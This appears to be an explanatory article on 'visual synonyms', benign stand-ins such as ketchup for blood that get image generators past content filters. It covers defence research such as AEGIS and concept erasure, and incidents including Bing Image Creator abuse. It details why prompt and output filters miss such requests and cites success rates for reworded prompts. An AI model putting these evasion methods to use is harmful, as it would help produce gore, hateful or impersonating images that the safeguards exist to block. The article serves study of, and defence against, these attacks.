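# Visual synonyms: how benign stand-ins get past the content filters of image generators

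## What a visual synonym is and why it gets past a filter

A visual synonym is a harmless word or image used in place of a similar-looking thing that an image generator refuses to draw. The usual example is ketchup. An image generator may refuse a prompt (a written request) for blood but accept one for ketchup, which can pass for blood in a picture. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave this example in 2022, when it let a limited group of people try its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, the risk document Pamela Mishkin and colleagues wrote for that trial, defines visual synonyms as prompts for things "visually similar to objects or concepts that are filtered", as quoted by an early user in *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*.

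Whether a word is a visual synonym depends partly on the user's purpose. "Ketchup" is a visual synonym when the user wants the picture to look like blood, but not when they want ketchup on a hot dog. What a generator forbids depends on its developer's rules. Mishkin and colleagues used "explicit" as shorthand for nudity and sexual content, hate, and violence or harm, and added that whether something is explicit depends on context, since people disagree, for instance, about what counts as hate speech.

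### From request to picture

Most research on visual synonyms concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. A text encoder first converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. Then, at each of a fixed number of steps, the model estimates the noise and removes some of it. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending generators against visual synonyms, describes how cross-attention layers match every region of the half-formed picture against the embedding at each step and bring in the parts of the text relevant to it. A decoder turns the end result into pixels. The starting noise differs from run to run, so one prompt yields many different pictures.

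DALL·E 2 used an extra step. According to *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of stereotypes in image generators, one component converted the caption into the embedding of an image, and a second drew a picture from that embedding. In both designs, the generator works from numbers and from what it has learned about which captions go with which pictures, rather than from dictionary definitions.

A developer can filter the prompt, the picture, or both. A prompt filter checks the request before the model draws anything. It may be a blocklist (a list of words or phrases that trigger a refusal), a classifier trained on examples to tell allowed text from forbidden text, or a language model. An output filter checks the finished picture before the user gets it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for the next version of the generator, describes a system with both. ChatGPT may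 refuse to pass a request on, a classifier checks the user's messages, and blocklists cover a variety of categories. ChatGPT also rewrites the request before the generator receives it, removing the names of public figures among other things. An image classifier can then block the finished picture.

Developers also filter the training data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it had collected for DALL·E 2, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Mishkin and colleagues thought this had made the model less able to produce explicit content on direct request. But users could still get similar results by describing what they wanted in visual terms.

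A model can draw something that looks like gore without having learned from gore. *The Freudian CLIP*, a Cybernetic Forests essay on DALL·E 2's prohibitions, discusses another of OpenAI's examples, a horse asleep in a pool of ketchup. The picture may suggest a mutilated animal, but the generator could have combined what it had learned about sleeping horses and ketchup, with no dead horse in the training data. People removing gore from a dataset would not think to remove pictures of ketchup.

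### Two prompts, one picture

Let *p* be a prompt and *g(p)* the picture that the generator makes from it. A prompt filter is a rule *F* that takes *p* and returns "pass" or "refuse". Any harm lies in the picture, because people who see a bloody picture have usually not read the prompt. Let *H(g(p))* be the verdict on whether the picture breaks the rules. Filtering prompts works as long as *F(p)* agrees with *H(g(p))*. For plain requests it mostly will, because people who want a picture of blood tend to write "blood".

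But *g* maps many different prompts to nearly the same picture. Let *x* be a request that names blood, and let *s* be the same request with ketchup in its place. Then *g(s)* can look very similar to *g(x)*, even though *s* and *x* differ in the word that *F* depends on. The filter blocks *x* but passes *s*, so the user still gets nearly the same picture. A more accurate model of word meanings would not fix this, because "ketchup" does not mean "blood". To block *s*, the filter would have to predict the picture that *g* would produce from it.

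Huang and colleagues give a stricter version with three prompts. Besides *x* and *s* they use a harmless control *b*, close in wording to *s*. In the ketchup case *b* might be the same sentence with mustard in it. They compare embeddings by cosine similarity, a number that equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. With *E* for the text encoder and δ for some positive margin, their first condition is:

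cos(*E(s)*, *E(b)*) − cos(*E(s)*, *E(x)*) ≥ δ

As text, the visual synonym must be closer to the harmless control than to the forbidden request, by at least δ. The second condition is that the picture *g(s)* must move away from *g(b)* and toward *g(x)*. Ketchup, for example, is close to mustard as a word but close to blood in a picture. Huang and colleagues call visual synonyms "semantically orthogonal" to forbidden concepts, which would mean a similarity of zero, but their condition requires only a gap between the two text similarities. A stand-in may therefore keep some trace of the forbidden meaning, which a strict enough text filter might detect.

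They also followed pictures as they formed, working mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator. At each step they compared the network's internal activity under a given prompt with its activity under a reference prompt that openly describes a forbidden scene. They scaled the results so that explicit prompts scored 1 and harmless ones 0. Prompts with visual synonyms started close to the harmless ones, then moved toward the explicit ones in the intermediate steps. Explicit prompts left strong traces in the network's early layers, while the traces of visual synonyms were concentrated in deep cross-attention layers. For bloody violence, about a tenth of the attention heads (the separate units that do the matching inside such layers) accounted for nearly 70% of the statistical association with unsafe content.

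These measures of resemblance do not by themselves establish causation, but they are consistent with a simple explanation. If the forbidden appearance takes shape only while the model generates the image, the text contains little of it for a filter to detect.

### The ketchup request at each filter

Suppose a user asks for ketchup in order to get blood, and the request meets a blocklist first. The blocklist compares strings of letters, finds no "blood" and lets the request through. Its maintainers could add "ketchup", and would then refuse everyone who wants a picture of a hamburger. (Blocking by letters seems to have been crude enough already: the early user who copied out OpenAI's definition met refusals over the painter Pissarro and over Moby Dick.)

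Year 2049's *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter piece on the launch, describes the generator returning nothing for a man with blood all over his shirt, but returning an image when the blood is replaced with ketchup. The writer was still on the waiting list, so the example illustrates OpenAI's point but doesn't test it. *ART* (2024), a study that trained a language model to write test prompts for image generators, provides firmer evidence. Only five of its 8,183 training prompts used ketchup for blood, yet the model learned the substitution and produced a prompt that passed the checks.

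A text classifier is more likely to catch a visual synonym because it can score the request as a whole. A horse asleep in a pool of ketchup is strange in a way that ketchup beside a plate of chips is not, and a classifier, or a language model asked to guess the user's purpose, could treat that strangeness as a warning. The warning is weak, though, because people often ask image generators for strange things, and being able to do so is a good part of the appeal.

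Mishkin and colleagues recognized that a proper remedy at this stage would require prompt classifiers "conditioned on the content they lead to", as well as on explicit language in the prompt. In the notation above, developers would train *F* on pairs of *p* and *H(g(p))*, so that it learns which innocent-sounding prompts produce forbidden pictures. That is the right target, but it takes a lot of work, because somebody has to generate and judge pictures for a great many prompts, and do it again when a new version of the generator changes *g*. Huang and colleagues consider a full list of visual synonyms impractical, because people can keep inventing new wordings.

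A prompt that looks unsafe can also produce a safe picture. For this reason, labels were unreliable when OpenAI, building its image classifier for DALL·E 3, at first labelled pictures as safe or unsafe according to their prompts.

An output filter checks only the generated image, *g(p)*. If *g(s)* looks like *g(x)*, the filter will tend to treat them alike, so changing the word usually won't help the user get past it. Checking the image has this advantage only for the kinds of content the filter was designed to catch. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion and found that it targeted sexual content but not violence or gore. Such a filter would allow images of both ketchup and blood. A filter that does cover gore has only pixels to go on, so if it blocks ketchup that looks like blood, it will also block some images in which the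 ketchup is just food.

### Accident and intention

Harmless prompts sometimes produce forbidden pictures when nobody is trying to get one. Mishkin and colleagues used a separate term for this, "spurious content", meaning explicit or suggestive imagery from a prompt that is neither and gives no sign that the user wanted any. In their example, which Cybernetic Forests quotes, a user asks for toys and gets images of non-toy guns. OpenAI kept the distinction in the DALL·E 3 system card, which describes visual synonyms as benign prompts that "represent an intent" to get racy content. Prompts without that intent, including one about a picnic in a park, also occasionally led an early version of the model to produce something suggestive, and the card treats these as a separate case.

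Some spurious content comes from what Mishkin and colleagues called reference collisions, in which one word refers to several things and the generator draws one that the user did not mean. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) documents how DALL·E 2 handled ambiguous words. It could draw both senses at once, as when a request for a seal opening a letter produced the animal holding a sealed letter. Such errors were rare when the prompt spelled out which sense the user wanted. A visual synonym differs from a reference collision because it relies on two things looking alike, and the word itself can be unambiguous, as "ketchup" is.

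Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the line between the two categories is "hard to draw and highly contextual". Their example was the eggplant, which is also a sexual symbol in text messages. They counted a person eating an eggplant as a benign collision. They counted a request whose wording made the eating itself look sexual as a purposeful one, "more akin to visual synonyms".

Both requests name the same vegetable and roughly the same act, and neither contains a forbidden word. They differ in what the user hopes to get, which a filter can only infer from the wording. People will sometimes write the suggestive version innocently, or the plain version in the hope of a suggestive image.

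Huang and colleagues' conditions do not mention intent, so they classify a prompt the same way no matter who typed it. That suits a developer whose rule concerns how pictures look, but it is less helpful to one deciding whether to suspend someone's account. Cybernetic Forests objects that OpenAI's distinction treats explicit content the generator produces unprompted as a system error, but treats a person who explores prompts to find where such content appears as a malicious actor. Its writer had been exploring prompts in this way out of curiosity about what the training data contained. The objection has some merit, since outside testers and people with bad motives may type the same words.

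### An older meaning, and a second example

The phrase "visual synonym" is older than image generators. The DALL·E 3 system card's "red liquid" example cites *Visual synonyms for landmark image retrieval* (Gavves, Snoek and Smeulders, 2012), which is about finding photographs of the same building in a large collection. *Landmark Image Retrieval Using Visual Synonyms* (Gavves and Snoek, 2010) had already used the term in that sense.

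*An Efficient Index for Visual Search in Appearance-based SLAM* (2013), a paper on robot navigation, explains how the "visual words" in this research are made. A program samples small patches from many images, describes each patch with a list of numbers and sorts the lists into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a visual word. The program can then represent a photograph by counting how often each visual word occurs in it, much as a search engine represents a page by its vocabulary. It can also look up other photographs that contain the same visual words.

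Two photographs of the same window ledge may yield patches that fall into different clusters, so the search misses the match. Gavves and colleagues used the term "visual synonyms" for pairs of visual words that are far apart in the numerical description but likely to cover patches of similar appearance. They looked for these pairs in images of landmarks because buildings don't move. According to the abstract of *Visual synonyms for landmark image retrieval*, image geometry can reveal when two features sit at nearly the same physical spot even though the method gave them different visual words.

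The 2012 paper uses visual synonyms to improve search, not to evade anything. The two senses are still similar, because both involve things that are far apart in one representation but look the same. Gavves and colleagues mean distance between clusters of image patches, while OpenAI means distance between English words.

The system card's definition is looser than the one from 2022. OpenAI described visual synonyms as benign words that can produce content it would like to moderate, without mentioning resemblance, and the new example was asking for "red liquid" instead of "blood". Ketchup is a different substance that looks like blood, but blood is a red liquid, so the new request describes the forbidden thing accurately without naming it. Treating "ketchup" as a code word for blood doesn't help a filter catch plain descriptions of colour and texture, and there are many of those.

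OpenAI concluded from tests on early versions of DALL·E 3 that visual synonyms "point to a weakness of input classifiers" and that a generator needs several layers of protection. This is sound, but another layer helps against a visual synonym only if it checks for what the synonym stands for. The blood example appears in the system card's section on racy content, and the image classifier described there is designed to detect racy pictures, not blood.

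## What controlled studies show about defences

A developer can check the words of a prompt, check the text encoder's embedding of them, intervene in the network during image generation, or check the finished picture. A visual synonym should get past the first two checks most easily, because the forbidden appearance forms only once generation begins. Researchers have tested defences at all four points, though mostly with other kinds of prompt.

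### Words and their embeddings

In 2024 two groups published filters that work on embeddings, because blocklists fail as soon as someone rewords a request. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured this failure in *Latent Guard*. They had a language model write short captions about hundreds of harmful concepts and a harmless version of each caption. A blocklist of the concepts classified 80.5% of the captions correctly when the harmful ones contained the listed words, but only 54.9% when synonyms replaced those words. Guessing would have scored 50%.

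Latent Guard, a filter by Liu and colleagues, adds a small trained layer on top of the text encoder. The layer compares the prompt with each concept on a list, giving most weight to the words relevant to that concept. It was trained on pairs such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", so that it placed the first close to "murder" and the second far from it. The filter blocks any prompt that comes too close to a listed concept. It correctly classified 82.8% of the captions with synonyms, and did almost as well on concepts absent from its training data.

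However, Liu and colleagues asked for synonyms that "carry a negative or harmful connotation", which excludes visual synonyms such as ketchup. The training may even make ketchup harder to catch, since the layer learns to keep harmless wording away from harmful concepts. Operators can add concepts to the list without retraining, but adding ketchup would block harmless prompts about hamburgers, as a blocklist would.

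Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, trained a language model to turn a prompt's embedding back into a sentence. Ordinary prompts come back nearly unchanged, while garbled prompts whose embeddings resemble those of pornographic requests come back as openly pornographic text. The filter refuses a prompt if the recovered sentence contains one of 25 listed words or differs too much from the original. With the threshold set to block 5% of harmless prompts, 11.68% of sexual attack prompts still succeeded on average.

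The filter would presumably return "ketchup" as "ketchup" and let it pass. The nearest thing to a test of this is I2P, a collection of human-written prompts that often contain no explicit words. 26.4% of its sexual prompts succeeded, compared with 3% to 10% for the four machine-made sets. To catch 95% of all the I2P prompts, the filter would also have had to block 35% of harmless prompts.

Work on prompts and embeddings has continued. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) moderates the generator with a "soft prompt", a learned set of numbers used instead of written instructions. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) alters only the prompts that are likely to produce unsafe pictures. This approach treats prompts according to what they lead to, as Mishkin and colleagues recommended in 2022, so it could in principle cover visual synonyms. But *AEIOU* (2024), which describes another defence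 of this kind, warns that robustness to one family of attacks does not necessarily carry over to another.

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that requests in plain language still passed the filters of modern generators. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reported the same for prompts that read as benign.

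### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. The developer usually specifies the concept by name, and the method adjusts the weights until that name stops producing the picture.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways that erasing a concept might work. It might make the model unlikely to draw the concept at all, or it might only disrupt how the prompt guides the image. In the second case, the model could still depict blood, for example, and a different word might lead it to do so. They also found a trade-off between limiting side effects and resisting attack prompts.

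Erasing "blood" from an image generator need not stop it from drawing red pools. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) maps how removing one concept affects others, and finds strong effects only on concepts related to it in meaning. By that account, erasing blood might damage pictures of wounds but would largely spare ketchup. The model also needs red, liquid and puddles for many harmless pictures. If erasure spares all of these, the model can still draw something that looks like blood.

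Image models can often still draw specific examples of a concept that has been erased. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, using 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials. After they erased "vehicle", the models still drew cars. Across six such categories, members of the erased class appeared in more than 80% of cases. Erasing "blood" should be even less likely to stop a model from drawing ketchup, because ketchup isn't a kind of blood in the way that a car is a kind of vehicle.

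Erasure also had large side effects. The unedited model drew the objects that erasure was supposed to leave alone about 92% of the time. After erasure, according to one automatic classifier, that rate fell to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method.

### Steering the model as it draws

Huang and colleagues designed AEGIS specifically to counter visual synonyms. It acts on attention heads, the units that match regions of the partly generated image with parts of the text or with other regions. Each layer adds up its heads' outputs, so a program can change one head's output, a vector *v*, without changing the others.

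To select the heads, the researchers ran the forbidden reference prompt again and recorded each head's contribution, *a*. They then measured how closely *v* resembled *a* for 60 prompts with visual synonyms and 60 harmless ones. Finally, they used sparse regression, a statistical method that discards all but the most informative measurements, to find the heads that best separated the two groups.

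They then checked that these heads respond to unsafe pictures in general. For each of the top five, they took the 20 strongest responses to a mixture of harmless prompts and visual synonyms. In the violence test, 96 of these 100 responses came from unsafe pictures, and in the nudity test all 100 did. For five heads chosen at random, the counts were 19 for violence and 9 for nudity. When explicit prompts replaced the visual synonyms, the count for the top heads was 100 in both tests. The same few heads therefore respond strongly to both explicit prompts and visual synonyms.

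AEGIS pushes the output of those heads away from the forbidden reference:

*v*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *v* − α · ω · ‖*v*‖ · *â*, where ω = min(1, max(0, cos(*v*, *a*)/β))

Here *â* is *a* scaled to length 1, ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, and α sets the strength of the push. The gate ω is 0 when the head's output doesn't resemble the reference, so nothing changes. It grows with the resemblance and reaches 1, which gives the full push, when the cosine similarity reaches β.

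The gate works more like a switch than the graded response Huang and colleagues describe, because they set β at 0.01 and almost any positive resemblance triggers the full push. The push is also strong, with α at 4.5 for violence and 6 for nudity. It applies to only about a tenth of the heads and raises the time per picture from 3.11 to 3.99 seconds.

The study compared AEGIS with 16 earlier defences. The table shows, for AEGIS and some of the earlier defences, the share of visual synonym prompts that still produced a forbidden picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

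| Defence | How it works | Violence | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| SafeClip | Retrains the text encoder | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| SafeGuider | Checks and edits the embedding | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| ESD | Erases the concept from the weights | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| SLD-Strong | Guides each step away from unsafe concepts | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| CAD | Suppresses heads tied to the concept | 0.12 | 0.12 |
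| AEGIS | Steers selected heads | 0.00 | 0.03 |

AEGIS did best on both violence and nudity. Its margin on violence is small, since 0.05 of the 121 prompts is only about six pictures. A defence that let through 2.5% of attacks in the long run would still block all 121 about one time in twenty. The nudity test, with 89 prompts, separates the defences more clearly.

SafeClip works only on the text encoder, yet it stopped nearly all the visual synonyms for violence. That is surprising if visual synonyms leave no trace of the harmful meaning in the text. A language model had adapted the test prompts from openly harmful ones, so the surrounding words may have kept some clues. A person who wrote the whole scene from scratch might leave fewer.

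The comparison also favoured AEGIS because Huang and colleagues had used visual synonyms to choose its heads, while the rival defences had been developed without them. When they added such prompts to ESD's training, the success rate of attacks against it fell to zero for violence and nudity. For AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against attack prompts, the rate fell to zero for nudity and about 7% for violence.

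AEGIS's developers argue that retraining rival defences on visual synonyms damages ordinary pictures. But the damage to ESD was modest. Its CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 30.58 to 29.56, while AEGIS scored 30.21 on nudity. AdvUnlearn's score rose. Much of AEGIS's advantage therefore seems to come from having visual synonyms to learn from, rather than from where it intervenes. The developers' sample pictures are better evidence for AEGIS, since the retrained rivals distorted some harmless scenes that it left intact.

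A low attack success rate means little without a check on picture quality. When Huang and colleagues steered attention heads chosen at random rather than deliberately, the rate also fell to zero, because the steering ruined the pictures.

AEGIS held up well against kinds of attack that were not used to choose its heads. On the hand-written I2P prompts, its attack success rates were 0.02 for nudity and 0.01 for violence, and on machine-made attack prompts they ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. Huang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew which heads AEGIS steers and adjusted prompts to avoid activating them. The adjusted prompts activated those heads less, but they drifted from their original meaning and almost never produced a forbidden picture.

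The test on harmless look-alikes was much more limited, with only five prompts for each concept, such as kitchen scenes with red food and shop displays with mannequins. AEGIS got a CLIP score of 34.77 on the violence look-alikes, higher than the unprotected generator's 33.26. A safety measure has no obvious reason to make harmless pictures match their prompts better, so the difference may well be chance. Five prompts are also far too few to estimate how often AEGIS would spoil harmless pictures.

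Huang and colleagues had to find the relevant heads again for other generators. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AEGIS cut the success rate of visual synonyms from 54% to 2% for nudity and from 51% to 4% for violence. On FLUX.1, a newer generator with a different architecture, it cut the rate from 85.39% to 39.70% for nudity and from 57.85% to 26.28% for violence. No other defence they tried on FLUX.1 did as well, but the near-zero rates on the older models do not reliably predict results on newer ones.

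The nudity figures also depend on a broad definition, since the automatic grader counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as violations. These made up 130 of its 252 detections in pictures from the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the starting rate of 0.98 overstates how often visual synonyms produced what most people would call nudity. The improvement was still real, because detections of exposed female breasts fell from 97 to 4.

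### The finished picture

Output filters avoid the problem of wording, but they miss many forbidden pictures even when nobody has disguised the request.

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested commercial and open classifiers against human judgements of 1,500 pictures from five open generators. The classifiers were usually right when they flagged a picture, but missed a large share of the harmful ones. They also could not reliably flag pictures that promoted hate speech or harmful stereotypes.

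That combination suggests a threshold chosen to avoid false positives. A lower threshold would catch more but would also block more harmless pictures. The prompts behind these pictures were deliberately crude. Visual synonyms may well produce milder or more ambiguous pictures, and the classifiers would probably catch even fewer of those.

*SafeVision* (2025) describes a newer image classifier that can apply an updated written policy and explain its verdicts, so a moderator could at least check whether it had mistaken ketchup for blood. But appearance can mislead image classifiers too. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) found that moderation accuracy fell to 0.209 for hate speech and 0.245 for hate symbols when they were hidden in optical illusions. A picture and caption that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, so a filter that checks each one alone may pass both.

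### From open models to commercial services

Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Researchers choose them because anyone can download the weights, and erasure and steering both need access to the inside of the network. Only the developer of a closed commercial generator could run the same experiments on it, and the results may differ. The FLUX.1 results show that a method that nearly solves the problem on one model may only halve it on another.

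Commercial services also use several defences at once, whereas these studies mostly tested them one at a time. Multiplying the individual failure rates gives the combined rate only if the defences fail independently. For example, if a prompt filter and an output filter each missed 30% of attacks and failed independently, 9% would get past both. Visual synonyms may break this assumption, because a vague or indirect request is more likely to pass the prompt filter and may also produce a more ambiguous picture.

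Automatic grading adds another uncertainty. AEGIS's score of 0.00 for violence means only that a classifier flagged none of the pictures, and people might still find gore in some of them. If the grader misses as much as the tools that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested, the true rates are higher for every defence. The ranking could also change, because a defence that only made blood fainter might do better with the grader than with a human viewer.

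Finally, a fixed set of prompts gives each attack one chance, while a real user can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. But a company can notice ten refusals in a row and suspend the account, which none of these experiments allowed for.

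## What developers' measurements and reported incidents show

OpenAI can test a closed commercial service with all its filters running, which outside researchers mostly can't do. It published figures on those filters in 2022, in 2023 and twice in 2026, but none of them measures visual synonyms separately. Press reports describe particular stand-ins that worked, but they can't show how many others failed.

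### Counting what the filters flagged

By 18 May 2022, users of the DALL·E 2 preview had made more than 3 million pictures. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that fewer than 0.05% of the pictures users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged pictures, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts behind them. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than about 0.015% of downloaded or publicly shared pictures.

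This figure counts only the violations that OpenAI found, and many more may have occurred. The true rate is the confirmed rate divided by recall, the share of violations that the flagging caught. The true rate was 0.015% if the flagging caught every violation, but 0.15% if it caught one in ten. To distinguish these cases, reviewers would also have to check a random sample of unflagged pictures. The sample would have to be large, since even at the higher rate 10,000 unflagged pictures would contain only about 14 violations. Jang reported no such check.

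Such a count probably misses violations that use visual synonyms, especially if the flagging relied on the words in prompts. Jang mentioned improvements to the text filters and automated detection but did not say what the detection examined. The preview's users were also a small group that OpenAI described as trusted, and they risked losing their access. People with less to lose might have tried harder to get around the filters.

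### Training a classifier on pictures

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built an output filter that scored every finished picture for racy content. At first, the developers used a text filter's verdicts on the prompts as training labels. In the notation used earlier, they wanted the output filter to learn *H(g(p))* but trained it on *F(p)*.

Some safe pictures were labelled unsafe as a result, but the opposite error matters more for visual synonyms. A racy picture generated from an innocent-sounding prompt would be labelled "safe" in the training data. The classifier would then learn to pass the kind of picture that the text filter already misses, so adding it as a second filter would not help much.

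The developers had too many pictures to relabel by hand, so they ran them through a Microsoft tool that scores how racy a picture looks. They then inspected 1,024 of the pictures to choose the score at which a label should change. This helped a great deal, but the classifier still missed many pictures in which only a small area was offensive.

To deal with this, the developers made artificial examples by pasting racy pictures into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area each time. A classifier trained on these alone might have learned to detect pasted rectangles, so the developers also made copies that were identical except that the pasted picture was harmless.

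The last change was to how the classifier handled pictures that weren't square. It had scored only the centre of these pictures, and the developers now had it score three crops and keep the highest score. The table shows how each change affected detection on 64 difficult racy pictures, along with the false positive rate on a separate test.

| Version of the classifier | Caught, out of 64 | False positives on the separate test |
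|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 1 (1.6%) | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned | 24 (37.5%) | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 (48.4%) | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste examples | 41 (64.1%) | 10.4% |
| Three crops | 50 (78.1%) | 10.4% |

Cleaner data accounted for 24 of the 49 extra pictures caught, and the cut-and-paste examples for ten. Adding three crops at the end caught nine more, but only one more when the developers tried them on the original classifier, so seeing the edges of a picture helped little until the classifier was better trained. The false positive rate fell by more than half, so the classifier wasn't just flagging more pictures of every kind. With only 64 pictures, though, the final classifier's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 86%.

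OpenAI also used the classifier during generation to reduce spurious content. When the classifier detected a racy picture, the system resubmitted the prompt and used the classifier to guide the new picture away from racy content. On a test set of innocent but leading prompts, the share of racy or borderline results fell to 0.7%. Like AEGIS, this method intervenes while a picture is forming, but only after the classifier has flagged a finished one.

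### Public figures without their names

OpenAI's outside testers found a similar gap in DALL·E 3's rules on public figures. They could get pictures of well-known people by leaving out the name and using suggestive keywords, which OpenAI called "the synonym effect". A blocklist of names doesn't catch these prompts. They are closer to asking for "red liquid" than for ketchup, because the keywords refer to the real person, not a lookalike.

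ChatGPT's own rewriting of prompts could cause the problem. After it replaced a famous name with a general description, the early generator sometimes drew the famous person anyway, presumably because the rest of the prompt still contained enough clues. With the name removed, a blocklist could no longer catch these prompts.

OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and an output filter for public figures. It then tested these changes on 500 prompts written by GPT-4, a language model, to request pictures of public figures. The share of pictures showing a public figure fell from 2.5% in the early version to zero in the launch version. Another 500 prompts came from trial users and were less explicit. About 0.7% of these still produced a public figure. ChatGPT, which checked the wording, refused 33.8%. The image generation component, which included the output filter, refused another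 29.0%, or about 44% of the requests that ChatGPT had let through. It is unclear how many of these 500 prompts described someone without naming them.

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had the same difficulty. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* describes a test in which the system blocked prompts that named the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On 10 October 2025, the testers tried describing him instead. The technology news site The Decoder reported on the test and called the filters for public figures inconsistent.

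### Bing Image Creator in 2023

Microsoft added DALL·E 3 to Bing Image Creator, its free image generator, around the start of October 2023. Within days, users of the forum 4chan were making antisemitic pictures with it and sharing advice on avoiding its filters. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes two checks in the service. It refused some prompts outright, apparently because they contained words on a list, and it could also block a picture after generation had begun.

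Bellingcat's investigators found that the service consistently refused certain words associated with Nazism but often accepted more specific terms for the same subject. Those terms named forbidden things directly and passed because they weren't on the list, so they weren't visual synonyms. The news site 404 Media came closer to a visual synonym when it got pictures evoking the attacks of 11 September 2001 by describing the scene in general terms. The service blocked explicit references to the attacks, but the technology site MobileSyrup explained that the filter didn't flag the objects in the scene because they were ordinary.

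Bellingcat also tried a detailed description that matched an Islamic State execution without naming the group. Image Creator reproduced the scene, while three competing generators struggled to follow the description. Better models may therefore be more vulnerable to this kind of request, because they more reliably put each harmless detail in the right place.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Bellingcat that the company was adding guardrails and filters and that some people were using the tool in unintended ways. OpenAI replied that Microsoft was responsible for its own safety measures. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters*, Microsoft also blocked related prompts and reviewed its safeguards.

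The clearest public case of a visual synonym for blood involved Image Creator. The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) reports that Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist, found a prompt in early October that replaced a reference to blood with a harmless lookalike. Image Creator responded with realistic pictures of mutilated politicians and members of ethnic minorities. The stand-in was only one part of a carefully worded prompt, so it's hard to say how much it contributed to the result.

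McDuffie twice reported the prompt to Microsoft's bug bounty programme, and Microsoft rejected it both times. It also rejected a submission from the Post's columnist. On 27 November Microsoft conceded that "there is more we could have done", and on 5 December it said it had improved its safeguards against this and similar prompts. By late December the original prompt had stopped working, but a version with a few words changed still produced pictures of people with severe injuries, though with less blood. The service blocked only some of the finished pictures.

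An output filter should have been able to detect the injuries regardless of how the prompt described them. It missed some, which is evidence that the filter was weak. An openly bloody prompt might have worked just as well if a user had got it past the first check.

OpenAI's own version of DALL·E 3 blocked McDuffie's prompt, as did most of the rival services that the Post tried. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Jones, a Microsoft engineer who had urged the company to withdraw its tool, thought the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model but said that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful pictures from it. The two companies used the same model with different safeguards, which probably explain much of the difference.

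### How far two layers overlap

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) has the most useful figures on how filters work together. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to provoke many kinds of forbidden pictures and ran them through the generator. An automated grader judged each picture, combining ten judgements into a consensus. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt layer, the image layer or both would have caught each violating picture. The grader also judged pictures that the filters would have let through, which avoids the main flaw of the 2022 count.

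The generator has a standard mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search. OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced so few violations.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
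| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode the prompt layer caught 529 of the 685 violating pictures and the image layer caught 598. Together they caught 658, a recall of 96.1%. If the two layers had missed pictures independently, the number missed by both would have been:

685 × (156/685) × (87/685) ≈ 20

The prompt layer missed 156 requests and the image layer missed 87. Both layers missed 27, somewhat more than if their misses were independent. The image layer missed 11% of the pictures from requests that the prompt layer had caught, and 17% of those from requests it had missed. Some requests seem to be harder for both layers, which would make sense if vague wording tends to produce ambiguous pictures. But the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce an association this strong about one time in twenty.

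Thinking mode shows almost no overlap. Independent misses would have left about 56 pictures, and 58 remained.

In thinking mode, the filters performed worse overall, with a combined recall of 87.5%. The prompt layer caught only 48% of the violating pictures, compared with 77% in standard mode. Yet undetected violating pictures made up nearly the same share of all generated pictures, at 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures, so it produced far fewer violating ones. This probably removed the easier cases, leaving the filters with requests whose purpose the model had failed to detect.

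Only the image layer caught 129 of the pictures in standard mode and 184 in thinking mode. These would include any visual synonyms that got past the prompt layer but not the image layer, along with plain requests that the prompt layer misjudged. The card does not report visual synonyms separately. The count of violations would omit any kind of picture that both the grader and the image layer overlooked.

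### A monitor that reasons about intent

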